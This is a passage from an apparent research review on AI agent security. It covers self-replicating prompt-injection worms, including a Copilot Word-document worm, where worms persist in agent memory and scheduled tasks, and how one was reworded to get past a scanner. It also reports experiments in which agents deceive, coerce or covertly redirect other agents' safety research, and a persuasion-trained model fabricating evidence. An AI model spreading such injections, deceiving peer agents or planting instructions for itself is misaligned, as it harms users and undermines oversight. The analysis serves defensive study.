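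Zha and Wang tested persistence and spread separately by changing what agents on framework A were allowed to do. Agents that could write files but not send messages stayed infected but did not infect others, while agents that could send messages but not write files passed the infection on and then lost it. Only agents that could do neither were safe, and they could do little useful work. An infection can spread from one agent to the next without persisting, but persistence lets one successful infection lead to many more.

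Where an agent stores the worm also matters. Zha and Wang wrote a program to search the frameworks' source code, and it found 31 places where saved text could return to the model, five through the system prompt and 26 through the user's turn. Agents obeyed text in the user's turn more often, even though developers train models to rank system instructions above the user's. Zha and Wang think models treat the system prompt as background and the user's turn as a job to do now, and that text nearer the end of the context has more influence. They report the difference only as "high" versus "lower".

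The riskiest of these places was the list of scheduled tasks, which the software reads at regular intervals. A worm stored there can send itself out at each scheduled run. On the thirty-minute schedule described earlier for one such agent, it could send new copies every half hour, day and night.

Something similar can happen without an attacker. When an agent's context fills up, the software asks the model to summarise it and continues from the summary, a step called compaction. Willison highlights an OpenAI report that some models in training deliberately planted instructions to themselves in these summaries. The instructions reached only the same agent and did not spread, but a model writing text that its successor obeys is the basic step of a worm.

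### A worm in Microsoft Word

The best evidence from a commercial product comes from Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, who showed that instructions hidden from readers in a Word document could spread through Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. When someone used the document as source material for a new one, Copilot could follow the instructions, changing the new text and copying the instructions into it. In the example from The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers*, the instructions halved the figures in a financial report.

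Willison (2026), in *AI Worming through Word*, quotes Måløy as explaining that the new document can pass the instructions to other documents without the original. Måløy confirmed this in his tests, according to iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm*. So the instructions were copied more than once, in a product in ordinary use.

Måløy reported the flaw to Microsoft on 6 March 2026, and Microsoft confirmed it on 31 March. In early April the company released a new version of Copilot's editing feature, which stopped the attack as he first worded it but not a reworded version. In *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs*, Joos (2026) counts two failed attempts to fix the flaw. Researchers customarily give a company 90 days before they publish. Måløy waited 144 days and published on 28 July, when the flaw was still open, but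 he withheld the text of the attack.

This case meets the first two conditions on a live product, but the third depended on people. The instructions spread when someone built a new document from an infected one, which might take days or weeks. Most documents are probably reused this way only a few times, though a company's standard template could be reused hundreds of times. Måløy showed that the copying works but did not measure how often. Every copy also passed through the same assistant, so the demonstration provides no evidence about spread between different assistants.

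Microsoft's difficulty is still a problem for the optimistic view, because few defenders will be in a better position. Microsoft controls Copilot centrally, knew the exact attack and had almost five months to respond.

### Transfer between models and frameworks

AgentWorm offers the best evidence that one worm can work on several models. It used the same message templates on every model and succeeded between 40 and 84 percent of the time, so an attacker would not have to know which of these models a target used. Nemotron comes from a different developer and had separate safety training, so the weakness is less likely to be limited to one model family.

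AgentWorm used Minimax-M2.5 except where it names another model, and it names none for the chains, so every agent in them probably ran on the most compliant of the five models. A chain that alternated between Minimax-M2.5 and Kimi-K2.5 would have broken sooner. How much sooner is hard to calculate, because the text might also change in different ways as different models rewrote it.

AgentWorm was harder to move between frameworks than Zha and Wang's worm. The AgentWorm researchers tested their attack on Hermes Agent, an independent framework that scans new packages for suspicious commands and reads a package in full only when needed. The scanner blocked every original version of the attack. After the researchers rewrote it, the attack succeeded in 57 percent of 60 trials, compared with 91 percent for the same route on OpenClaw. Hermes therefore had the same underlying weakness, but the OpenClaw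 worm could not have spread to it unless someone rewrote the attack.

Zha and Wang report an infection that spread between agents on different frameworks. An infected agent on one framework wrote to a shared channel, an agent on another framework saved the message in its own files, and the infection continued for three hops with no adaptation. They do not name the affected frameworks, so we can't tell whether any of them had a scanner like Hermes's. They compared GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash in a separate test, so we also don't know whether the worm could pass from one model to the other and back.

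OpenAI's results provide even less evidence about transfer between models. According to CBINEWS, the attacker and its targets were based on the same model, GPT-5.4-mini in one case and GPT-5.5 in the other.

### Evidence from real agent networks

AgentWorm uses its success rates to project how an infection would spread among 40,000 OpenClaw agents. It assumes that each infected agent meets five others per cycle and that operators clean 5 percent of infected agents per cycle. Even if every agent ran on Kimi-K2.5, each infection would at first produce 5 × 0.40 = 2 more per cycle, and about 95 percent of agents would end up infected. If operators cleaned half of the infected agents every cycle, 37 to 58 percent of all agents would still be infected in the long run, depending on the model.

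The success rates in this projection come from experiments, but the number of contacts is an assumption, and a demanding one. The 40 percent figure is based on up to three attempts of eight turns with each target, so five targets could require 120 turns of conversation in one cycle, and the projection doesn't specify how long a cycle lasts.

With one contact per cycle and half of the infected agents cleaned, the projected outbreak dies out if the cleaning also catches half of the agents infected during that same cycle. If new cases can't be cleaned until the next cycle, the number infected grows by about 13 percent per cycle at the average success rate. The outcome therefore depends as much on how many agents an OpenClaw agent writes to in a day, and how soon its owner would notice a problem, as on anything the experiment measured.

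The researchers expect real outbreaks to be slower. Real channels are full of other messages, which make the worm less prominent. People may see an agent asking a colleague to change its instructions and intervene. Messaging services also cut long messages and block some content. But OpenClaw agents do interact with strangers on public platforms such as Reddit and Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They post there and treat what they read much like any other message.

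The researchers collected OpenClaw configuration files published on GitHub to see how well real agents are protected. Of the 82 files they could read, three restricted which commands the agent could run, and none confined the agent to a sandbox, a closed environment whose changes disappear afterwards. Sandboxing was the only built-in setting that completely stopped the worm in their tests. About 62 percent of the files required a password or similar check on who could use the agent, but this doesn't protect against a malicious message the agent reads while working for its owner.

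The sample is small, and people who publish their settings may not be typical. Only 14 of the files came from active deployments, and the rest were mostly templates and backups. None of the 36 backup files had sandboxing, but that result is statistically compatible with a true rate of nearly 10 percent. Still, the survey gives little reason to think that most owners had switched on the relevant protection by April 2026.

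### Whether a worm has spread in the wild

As of early October 2026, all of these worms were still researchers' demonstrations. AgentWorm ran on private networks, and Zha and Wang used only their own accounts and agents. CBINEWS quotes OpenAI as saying it had no indication that self-replicating injections had played a part in a real incident. *I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm*, published on 18 August by the security writer Miessler, still treated such a worm as a future event.

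Injections that don't copy themselves already work against real products. Cross describes three flaws in Salesforce's Agentforce that let a poisoned sales form take over an agent and steal customer records without anyone clicking anything. The security company Zenity Labs disclosed them in September, after Salesforce had fixed them. An attacker who can do that has met the first condition but may have no use for the other two, because stealing one company's records is profitable without any copying.

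Miessler suggests another reason for the quiet, which is that attackers may be collecting targets and waiting until most people have an AI that reads their email. He expects that by late 2026 or early 2027. He offers no evidence that anyone is doing this, but the reasoning seems sound. A worm that fails today because too few agents read one another's messages could succeed later with the same text, unless models get better at resisting it faster than the connections between them multiply.

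The lack of known cases is only modest evidence for the optimists. A worm that only made agents send a few extra lines might go unnoticed for some time, and OpenAI can report only the incidents it knows about. A fast, destructive outbreak on the scale of AgentWorm's projection would be much harder to miss.

### A test that would settle the dispute

Self-replicating prompts spread through long chains of agents running compliant models, but the best models rarely obeyed them. None of these studies tracked a worm through a mixed population of current models with the protections their owners normally use.

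A decisive experiment would test the leading closed models and popular open ones, on more than one framework, as they did real work such as answering email and reviewing code. The usual filters and permission checks would stay on. The attacker would get a fixed budget to develop a worm beforehand, since using a prompt from an old paper would make the defenses look stronger than they are. Researchers would then record every message an infected agent sent, which agents read it, whether they followed its instructions and whether they passed the worm on.

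The results would have to be broken down by pairs of models. Five models make 25 combinations of sender and receiver, so AgentWorm's standard of 50 trials each would take 1,250 trials for a single route. The later hops matter most because rewriting should have damaged the prompt by then. If each agent has three readers, the prompt must succeed one time in three for each infected agent to infect one other on average. About 200 independent exchanges at the fourth or fifth hop could distinguish that rate from 25 percent, whereas 30 would leave a margin of error of about 17 percentage points.

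Data on how many readers each agent has must come from real deployments. Companies that run agents already log who writes to whom, and could publish the distribution of reader counts without revealing the messages' contents. If most agents have three readers and a few have three hundred, the average would be a poor guide to how far a prompt spreads, which would depend largely on the models those few agents run on.

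## Can an aligned model be talked into harmful action by another model?

A prompt worm tends to weaken as agents reword it, but an argument might survive better because an agent that accepts it can restate it. If one model can talk another into doing harm, and the second can then talk a third into it, a compromise could spread without any agent copying hidden instructions.

Suppose a colleague tells the code reviewer that small changes don't need tests. The reviewer might only say that it agrees, or it might also approve an untested change. It might even keep approving untested changes in later sessions and repeat the argument to other reviewers. Researchers often call all three outcomes persuasion, but most experiments measure only what the model says. A compromise would spread only if the reviewer repeated the argument to others.

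Besides persuasion, Smith and colleagues tested deception, which relies on false premises, and coercion, which relies on threatening or imposing penalties. A deceiver has to work out what the target can't check and keep its story consistent. An agent using coercion can threaten the target's access to the tools it depends on or its ability to finish its tasks, even if the target feels nothing.

### Changing what a model says

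In *Persuade Me if You Can*, Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models discuss 961 disputed claims, such as whether shops should be allowed to sell lab-grown meat, and 817 false answers to factual questions. One model rated its agreement from 1 to 5, received up to four arguments from the other and then gave a final rating. GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, both from 2024, were the most persuasive. The first two arguments usually had the most effect.

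When a claim was false, models often moved toward agreeing with it during the conversation, but partly reversed when the researchers reminded them of the claim and asked for a final view. This may be conformity, where a model goes along with its partner without changing its mind. Bozdag and colleagues also suggest that some stronger models had persuaded the weaker models arguing for the claim to soften their position, and were agreeing with that softer version.

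To check these ratings, the researchers also had models choose between written answers. The choices matched the ratings more than 90 percent of the time in most settings, but the models were only choosing answers in a test, not taking harmful actions.

In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025) asked models multiple-choice questions about professional knowledge and safety. They then sent each model three messages arguing for a wrong answer if it had answered correctly, or for the right answer if it had not. On the knowledge questions, GPT-4o abandoned 51 percent of its correct answers and accepted 85 percent of the corrections. The much smaller Llama-3.1-8B abandoned 97 percent and accepted 99 percent, so it agreed almost regardless of whether the messages were right.

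Models seem harder to persuade when the right choice is clear. *Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models* (2024) found that persuasion was largely ineffective in such cases, while the two most persuadable models it tested changed their chosen action in almost half of a set of ambiguous dilemmas. If this also holds for current agents, an adversary would do better to make a harmful action look like a judgement call than to argue openly for harm.

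### Changing what an agent does

Smith and colleagues' experiments, mostly run in August and September 2026, address the question more directly because the target had to make a decision. In three of their five settings, one agent sought a reviewer's approval for something that deserved rejection: a product feature that broke data-protection policy, code with a security flaw, or a research report that departed from its registered plan. The agents seeking approval ran on six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The reviewers ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemma 4 31B. They approved about 8 percent of requests when there was no attempt to influence them.

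In the fourth setting, two assistants negotiated a meeting time for managers of equal rank. Each manager's preferred slot clashed with something important in the other's calendar, and only one slot suited both. Normally, the assistants chose that slot 97 percent of the time.

| Instruction to the influencing agent | Rise in reviewers' approvals | Won its preferred meeting slot | No meeting agreed |
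|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | – | 3% | 0% |
| Persuade | 19 points | 36% | 35% |
| Deceive | 31 points | 70% | 13% |
| Coerce | 6 points | 54% | 45% |

The researchers told the persuading agents not to invent facts, but 57 percent of their conversations with reviewers contained a false claim. When they kept only the conversations that followed the rules, the effect of persuasion was still 18 points, so the agents could sway reviewers without stating anything demonstrably false.

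Some of the rise may come from giving reviewers more chances to approve. Baseline conversations ended at the reviewer's first decision, while an influencing agent could continue after a rejection and get up to four decisions. If a reviewer had an independent 8 percent chance of approving each time, four decisions would produce at least one approval 28 percent of the time, about the same rate as with persuasion. But the decisions were probably not independent, since whatever led a reviewer to reject something once could lead it to do so again. Agents told to coerce also had up to four chances, but approvals rose by only 6 percentage points. Unless threats made reviewers less likely to approve, extra chances probably explain only a minority of persuasion's effect.

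Threats themselves seem to have had little effect. When reviewers rejected a request after a threat, they identified the coercion 80 percent of the time and usually said it did not affect their decision. When they approved a request, they never gave the threat as a reason. The coercion figure across all runs is also low because Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to coerce in 95 percent of its conversations with reviewers.

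In the scheduling negotiations, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up its position only 1 percent of the time when the other agent used arguments to persuade it, but 53 percent of the time when the other agent gave it false information. For GPT-5.4-mini, the rates were 62 and 84 percent. On average, the influencing agent gained nothing from persuasion, because it often held out for its preferred slot and ended up with no meeting. That outcome might still serve an adversary that only wanted to disrupt the other manager's work.

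These results are weaker evidence about the best available defenders, because the reviewers included two small models and all ran with extended reasoning switched off. Smith and colleagues also did not control for whether models recognised that they were being tested.

### Redirecting a colleague's safety research

The fifth setting comes closest to subverting a defender agent, because the target was doing AI safety research. Two agents pursued separate lines of research on weak-to-strong generalisation, the problem of training a stronger model with supervision from a weaker one. They took turns over 16 sessions and shared files, a program for evaluating results and a forum for posting findings.

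In some runs, one agent had the secret task of getting its colleague to switch to a different research direction. It had no authority over the colleague, could not threaten it or message it directly, and could influence it only by posting on the forum. The researchers told it not to fabricate results, and it rarely did.

In the first of three scenarios, the colleague was testing a way to give more weight to training examples with reliable labels, and the influencing agent promoted research on the model's internal workings as the natural next step. In the second, the colleague had a promising but uncertain early result, and the influencing agent tried to make it look too noisy to pursue. In the third, the colleague was supposed to explore several approaches, and the influencing agent promoted one that the researchers had labelled a dead end.

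A small model, GPT-4.1-mini, then scored how far the colleague's work had moved towards the new direction. Moving at least halfway counted as a change of course. When the other agent pursued its own research honestly, the colleague changed course in 0 to 16 percent of runs, depending on the pair of models. Giving the other agent a hidden goal raised the rate by an average of 21 percentage points. The rise was statistically significant in 12 of the 23 pairs, and no pair showed a significant fall.

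Models varied greatly in how well they redirected a colleague. Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised the rate at which its colleague changed course by more than 62 percentage points when the colleague was a copy of itself. Its effect was not limited to copies, since it did about as well against GPT-5.4-mini, which changed course in 68 percent of runs instead of 4 percent. Grok 4.1 Fast was also among the most effective, while GPT-5.4 had little or no measurable effect, so skill at redirecting a colleague does not simply follow from general ability.

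Longer contact probably helps the influencing agent. In a pilot with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, which also gave the influencing agent a list of rhetorical tactics, the colleague changed course in 20 percent of 15 runs with eight sessions and 64 percent of 207 runs with sixteen. It also changed course in all three runs with 64 sessions, but that is too few runs to support a firm conclusion.

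The colleague broke no rules by changing direction, since good researchers respond to what their peers find and the alternatives were real research ideas. The experiment shows that an adversary can misdirect a defender's work without changing the defender's goals, which could matter a great deal if agents take over much of safety research. It does not show that an aligned agent can be persuaded to want something harmful. Human raters checked the automatic scoring in the other four settings but not in this one, so the size of the effect is less certain here.

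### Whether the influence lasts

Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) tested whether persuading an agent on one subject changes how it later does an unrelated task. They call this persuasion propagation, though the term refers to a single agent's later behaviour, not to spread between agents.

The researchers first tested whether changes of opinion lasted. They asked an agent its view on a controversial subject, argued for the opposite view, and then asked eight unrelated questions before returning to the subject. With GPT-4.1-nano, between 63 and 69 percent of all trials ended in a change that lasted through the unrelated questions, depending on the kind of argument. But 52 percent ended in a lasting change even when the researchers used no persuasive tactic. With Llama-3.1-8B, 87 percent of trials without a tactic ended in a lasting change, and arguments made such changes less common.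 Much of what looks like persuasion in small models may therefore be a readiness to agree with almost anything.

The researchers then gave agents a web research or coding task after a persuasive conversation, a neutral one or none. Web research took 56 percent longer after persuasion than after neutral conversation, and agents visited 16 percent more websites. Coding took half as long, and the revisions were larger. These effects look less impressive when the persuaded agents are compared with agents that had no earlier conversation.

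| Earlier conversation | Average time on web research | Average time on coding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83 seconds | 21 seconds |
| Neutral | 61 seconds | 51 seconds |
| Persuasive | 96 seconds | 25 seconds |

On both tasks, agents that had heard persuasive arguments behaved more like agents with no earlier conversation than like agents that had made neutral small talk. The small talk may therefore have caused most of the difference between the agents that heard arguments and those that made small talk.

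Other results make it doubtful that a change of belief was responsible. Web activity rose whether or not the persuasion worked, and more persuadable agents did not reliably show larger shifts. When Jeong and colleagues told an agent that it held a belief, without arguing for it, the agent made fewer web searches than usual. The times varied greatly between runs.

None of these changes was harmful in itself. The persuasion and the task also took place in one conversation, so the experiment did not test whether an agent stays persuaded after its context is cleared.

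### Whether capability helps the persuader or the target

More capable models generally persuade better. *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024) found that persuasiveness generally increased with model size, but that targeted training could make small models much more persuasive.

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to persuade a larger one. Using records of historical criminal trials from the Old Bailey in London, they had the small model act as prosecutor and the larger one as a juror who initially put the chance of conviction at 10 percent. They rewarded the prosecutor almost entirely for raising that estimate. Before training, the prosecutor raised it by 49 percentage points over three rounds. After training, it raised it by 86, to about 96 percent.

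It also became much less honest. The model invented more than six pieces of evidence per trial, up from about one, although nobody had told it to lie. Later versions were worse at recognising their own inventions as false, so some of the fabrication was probably sincere error, which a defender looking only for signs of deliberate lying would miss.

The evidence that more capable models resist persuasion better is mixed. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which larger models and reasoning models were harder to persuade. In Tan and colleagues' test, GPT-4o also kept more of its correct answers than GPT-4o-mini. But newer models were not always more resistant. Qwen2-7B abandoned 68 percent of its correct answers, while its successor, Qwen2.5-7B, abandoned 90 percent.

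Persuading well and resisting well also seem to be separate skills. GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B were about equally persuasive in Bozdag and colleagues' experiments, but GPT-4o was over 50 percent more resistant to false claims. On disputed claims, GPT-4o became easier to persuade than GPT-4o-mini in longer conversations. That may not be a weakness, since a model ought to be more flexible about disputed topics, such as lab-grown meat, than about established facts.

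A population could therefore contain agents that are very persuasive but also easily persuaded, which would be the worst combination for defenders. Greater capability can make agents better at both persuading and resisting persuasion, so it alone doesn't determine whether persuasion between agents will become more or less dangerous.

### Openness to reasons and firm commitments

A reviewer needs to respond to good arguments, such as a colleague's evidence that a failing test is itself broken. But it can't check everything a colleague tells it. An adversary can choose which true facts to mention, or invent facts that are hard to check, and a reviewer that reasons well from misleading premises will reach the wrong conclusion. Better reasoning helps the reviewer notice contradictions, but it can't supply missing facts.

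Smith and colleagues think persuasion may be the hardest kind of influence to guard against, because agents that work together need to be able to persuade one another. Developers can, by contrast, try to train models never to threaten or deceive one another.

The natural reply is that an agent can let an argument change its beliefs without abandoning its commitments. The reviewer may be convinced that testing a button's colour would reveal nothing, and still refuse to approve the change because company policy requires a test. If the argument is good, the colleague can take it to the people who set the policy.

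Claude Sonnet 4.6 behaved somewhat like this in the scheduling negotiations. It offered a compromise in 94 percent of the persuasion runs and almost never conceded more. But it gave way about half the time when the other assistant lied, because its position depended on what it believed about the other manager's needs.

In the code reviews, persuasion raised approvals by 28 points, more than in either of the other review settings, even though the reviewers' policy said that urgency and business pressure had no bearing on how serious a flaw was. The reviewers still had to judge how serious each flaw was, so an adversary could persuade even an agent committed to blocking serious flaws that a particular flaw was minor. A rule that every change must pass a test leaves less room for argument, as long as the reviewer runs the test itself.

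Fixed rules also block good exceptions. An urgent security repair might have to wait while the reviewer finds someone who can waive the test. That delay seems acceptable when approval could do serious damage and a person is available to decide, but fixed rules would make an agent nearly useless for work that consists mostly of judgement, such as choosing a research direction.

### Training models to resist bad persuasion and accept good

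*Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) found that training models only to resist persuasion helped them keep correct answers but left them unable to accept corrections. Training them on examples of both resisting and accepting persuasion gave the best overall accuracy. It also made pairs of models working together more reliable, because their results depended less on which model went first.

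Tan and colleagues used a similar approach on Llama-3.1-8B. They trained the model on pairs of replies to prefer the one that rebutted a misleading argument or accepted a sound one. This training raised its accuracy on safety questions after three misleading messages from 4 percent to 77 percent. Neither a standing instruction to weigh evidence carefully nor training on resistance alone improved both the model's resistance to misleading arguments and its openness to sound ones.

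This is a large improvement, but the model still ended up with a wrong answer to nearly a quarter of the safety questions. The test also used the same kinds of argument as the training, although the questions were new. An adversary could look for arguments that the training missed, much as Nasr and colleagues broke the injection defences by finding attacks that those defences didn't stop. *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025) found that no single persuasive strategy worked best in every context, and trained models to choose one to suit the context. A useful next test would pit a persuader trained this way against a target trained to resist.

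Developers can also try to make the persuaders more honest. Wei and colleagues got their best results by combining guidance on acceptable strategies, a few examples of honest persuasion and penalties for dishonest tactics. Training the model to detect fabrications did not reliably help by itself. These measures could reduce accidental deception by ordinary agents, but they would not stop an adversary from training a persuader without them.

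### Persuaded agents as persuaders

None of these experiments lets a persuaded agent then persuade another, so there is no measured transmission rate for persuasion. Smith and colleagues studied only pairs of agents, so a persuaded agent had no third agent to influence.

If each redirected researcher matched their average effect and changed the course of 21 percent of the colleagues who read its posts, it would need roughly five readers for the reproduction number to reach one. But a redirected researcher has no secret goal of converting others, so it might not try. If it did, one that sincerely agreed with the adversary's argument might be more persuasive than the adversary, since Bozdag and colleagues found that most models were more persuasive when they agreed with what they were arguing.

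Researchers could extend the research forum to test this directly. After one agent had redirected another, they would remove the first and add a new agent that had seen none of its posts. They would then compare how often the new agent changed course when working with the redirected agent and with one that had chosen the same direction independently. The difference would show whether the first agent's influence made the second recruit others more actively, beyond the ordinary effect of its research. Repeating the test with a harmful plan instead of a research direction would show whether an aligned agent passes on something it should have refused.

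The effect of the number of persuaders also needs testing. These experiments mostly involve one agent and one persuader, but in the July attack on Hugging Face, an agent could see hundreds of other agents already taking part. Researchers could keep the argument the same and vary only how many other agents endorse it, to separate the effect of the argument from the pressure to conform. They would also need to clear the agent's context between some conversations, since an agent that forgets why it agreed may have to be persuaded again.

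## Do language models favour other AIs and what they write?

An agent might also accept a message just because another AI wrote it. Such a preference would raise the transmission rate without anyone designing an attack around it. For example, if each compromised agent reached eight others, increasing a malicious message's success rate from 10 to 15 percent would raise the reproduction number from 0.8 to 1.2, enough for an outbreak to grow.

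A language model could favour other AIs or their writing for two reasons. It may prefer the way AIs write, even if it doesn't know who the author is, or it may trust a sender because it believes the sender is an AI.

### AI–AI bias

In *AI–AI bias* (2025), Laurito, Davis and colleagues tested the first preference by having models choose between two descriptions of the same item, one by a person and one by a model. The items were 109 products from a shopping site, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B) both wrote descriptions and made choices.

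The researchers asked which product to recommend, which paper to include in a literature review and which film to buy, rather than which text was better. A model that consistently chose the item with the AI-written description was therefore treating the writing as evidence about the item.

They also tried to give both versions the same facts. GPT-4 reduced each seller's product description to a plain list of features, and the models wrote from that list. For papers, the models read everything except the abstract and wrote a new one of about the same length. For films, the models had only the title and year, so their summaries may have differed from Wikipedia's in content as well as style.

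Thirteen research assistants, six for each type of item, made the same choices without knowing who had written what.

| Items and AI writer | People chose the AI version | Models chose the AI version |
|---|---|---|
| Products, GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Papers, GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Films, GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Products, GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
| Papers, GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Films, GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

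The gap is very large for products and much smaller for abstracts and film summaries. People also preferred GPT-4's abstracts and film summaries, which may simply have been better. The 2024 preprint, also called *AI-AI Bias*, described the evidence of bias as clear for products but inconclusive for papers, partly for this reason. Six judges per type of item are too few to represent human taste, and Laurito and colleagues call their human comparison preliminary.

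Models often choose whichever option comes first, as GPT-4 did about 73 percent of the time with films. The researchers showed every pair in both orders, so this habit could not favour the AI versions, but it could hide a preference for them. For example, a model might choose the first text 80 percent of the time regardless of content, and the AI text in 90 percent of the remaining cases. Overall, it would choose the AI text only 58 percent of the time.

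### Whether a model prefers its own writing

A general preference for AI writing would help any AI that sends messages to a language model. If a model prefers its own writing, copies of it could influence one another more easily, so an adversarial agent would benefit from running on the same model as its targets.

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng distinguished self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own output, from self-recognition, its ability to tell that output from other text. A model can favour its own output without recognising it, but they found a link between the two when three models judged summaries.

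Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, looked for self-preference in the data from Laurito and colleagues, using 21,828 of their valid trials. Let y<sub>ij</sub> be how often model j chose text by model i over the human version. The analysis splits this share into parts:

y<sub>ij</sub> = μ + a<sub>i</sub> + b<sub>j</sub> + γ[i = j] + e<sub>ij</sub>

Here μ is the overall average, a<sub>i</sub> is how strongly models in general favour the writer's text, b<sub>j</sub> is how strongly the choosing model favours AI text from any writer, and e<sub>ij</sub> is noise. The bracket equals one when the writer and chooser are the same model and zero otherwise, so γ is a model's extra preference for its own text. For products, models chose the AI text over the human version 78.8 percent of the time when they had written it and 77.5 percent of the time when another model had, which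 makes γ 1.3 percentage points.

Across all three types of item, γ was 1.9 points. Żatuchin tested whether chance could explain this by reassigning the choosers' names in all 120 possible ways, and 17 of these gave a value at least as high. The test had a 97 percent chance of detecting a true preference of 5 points, so a preference that large is unlikely, but it could easily have missed one of 2 or 3 points. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77 and 95 percent of the time. The models seem to share a preference for AI writing, with little sign that each favours its own.

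Żatuchin runs a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the question is relevant to its business. The calculations use public data, so others can check them. But all five models date from 2024 or earlier.

Newer experiments that Żatuchin reviews also show small or inconsistent effects. Yang and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models pairs of equally good answers. Eight models favoured their own answers and nine favoured the other model's. Roytburg and colleagues (2026) found that only about half of previously reported cases of self-preference held up against a comparison based on each judge's usual voting pattern. Guey and Bougault (2026) found no self-preference in four families of mid-tier models, though they could not rule out effects below 13 points.

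However, Awuni and colleagues (2026) found that judges from four open-weight families raised the scores of models in their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 points, although no judge scored its own output. Żatuchin summarises two 2025 studies as suggesting that some leading models may also have a stronger bias than average. One of them, *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025), concerns models that screen job applications.

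### Quality, familiarity and recognition

A model might favour AI text because the text is better, because it is more familiar, or because the model recognises its author. Each explanation has some evidence behind it, again mostly from research that Żatuchin reviews.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used tasks with checkable answers and found that strong models' preference for their own answers was mostly justified, because those answers were right. Wataoka and colleagues (2024) found that models gave higher scores to text they found predictable, whoever wrote it. Since a model's own output is usually predictable to it, familiarity alone could look like self-preference. When Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) rewrote competing answers in the same style, self-preference fell by a third to a half.

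The evidence that models recognise their own writing is weaker. Davidson and colleagues (2024) and Bai and colleagues (2025) found that they could not do so consistently. But a model doesn't need to recognise its writing if someone tells it who the author is. Chae and colleagues (2026) found that labelling an answer as the judge's own was enough to change its score.

To separate the explanations, researchers would need pairs of texts whose quality they had judged without the model. If a preference disappeared when the texts were equally good, quality was the cause. If it remained then but disappeared once the texts were also equally predictable to the model, familiarity was the cause. Researchers could then vary the true author and the stated author separately. If the preference depended on the stated author, it would come from what the model believed about that author. If it still depended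 on the true author when no author was stated, and the earlier checks had ruled out quality and familiarity, that would suggest the model recognised the author.

A fourth explanation is that models favour text that agrees with the answer they would already give. In *Blinded by Generated Contexts* (2024), four models answered questions using one passage from a search and one that a model had written. Żatuchin calculates that they favoured their own passages by an extra 15 points. However, a model's own passage usually restates the answer it would give anyway, so the models could have been favouring agreement rather than their own style. Copies of one model share a style and would also give many of the same answers, so these two causes are hard to separate in a real group of agents.

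### The same request from a user and from an agent

An attacker cares more about whether a model will do what another AI asks than about whether it favours AI-written text. In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tested whether models would install malicious software on the machine they were running on. The request came from a user, from hidden text in a document the agent looked up, or from another agent that had read such a document.

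The latest version of the paper covers 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers wrote six versions of the request, ran each up to three times and counted a model as vulnerable if it complied even once.

| Source of the request | Vulnerable models, first version of the paper (17 models) | Vulnerable models, latest version (18 models) |
|---|---|---|
| User | 41% | 94% |
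| Retrieved document | 53% | 83% |
| Another agent | 82% | 100% |

The first version suggested that models were twice as likely to be vulnerable to an agent as to a user. In the latest version, only Llama 4 accounts for the difference, because it refused the user but obeyed the agent. A model counts as vulnerable if a single attack succeeds, which may hide a difference in how often each source succeeded. For example, the most effective wording through documents worked in 78 percent of attempts, while the most effective wording through another agent worked every time.

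However, the receiving agent's role and the wording changed along with the sender. The agent's only job was to carry out instructions from other agents and return the results, so it may have obeyed because of that role. The user's message and the document were worded to press the model to act, while the other agent simply passed on the command. Lupinacci and colleagues attribute the result to trust between agents, but their design can't separate trust from the effect of the job description.

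A smaller test supports this doubt. Three of the models were given a tool that could only check network connections. The attack still worked when it came from a user or a document, but it failed when it came from another agent, because the receiving agent used only the network address it needed and ignored the rest. With a more flexible tool, attacks from another agent worked again. In this test, the receiving agent's tool mattered more than any general trust in AI senders.

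### Identical answers with different labels

In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) gave 12 open-weight models questions with one correct answer, along with answers from seven peers who all chose the same wrong option. They varied only the description of who the peers were, and measured how often a model switched from the answer it gave alone to the peers' wrong one.

In some trials, the researchers told the model that its peers were AI assistants like itself or human participants. In others, they assigned it to an arbitrary "Group Blue" and its peers to either Blue or Green.

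| Description of the peers | Model adopted their wrong answer |
|---|---|
| None | 13.3% |
| AI assistants | 17.4% |
| Human participants | 11.8% |
| Same colour group | 16.4% |
| Other colour group | 4.2% |

The models followed AI peers somewhat more than unlabelled ones, and this difference was statistically significant. They followed human peers slightly less than unlabelled ones, but that difference was not significant. A meaningless colour had nearly as much effect as the AI label, so the models may have been favouring any group they belonged to, not AIs in particular.

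When the models were asked to reason before answering, their conformity to unlabelled peers halved to 6.7 percent, and the labels "AI" and "human" no longer made a significant difference. Agents often reason before they act, so the effect could be small in practice, although cheaper agents may skip that step.

Other labels had larger effects. The models adopted their peers' wrong answer 19.6 percent of the time when told the peers were "safety-aligned", and 6.2 percent of the time when told they were not. An adversarial agent could easily claim to be safety-aligned.

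A correct dissenter did not reliably help either. When seven members of the model's own group gave a wrong answer and one member of another group gave the right one, the model followed the wrong majority 21.4 percent of the time, compared with 16.7 percent when nobody dissented. These figures are averages over groups based on colour, model family and whether the peers were AI or human. The difference was smallest when a human disagreed with AIs, the case most relevant to a person warning agents that one of them is compromised.

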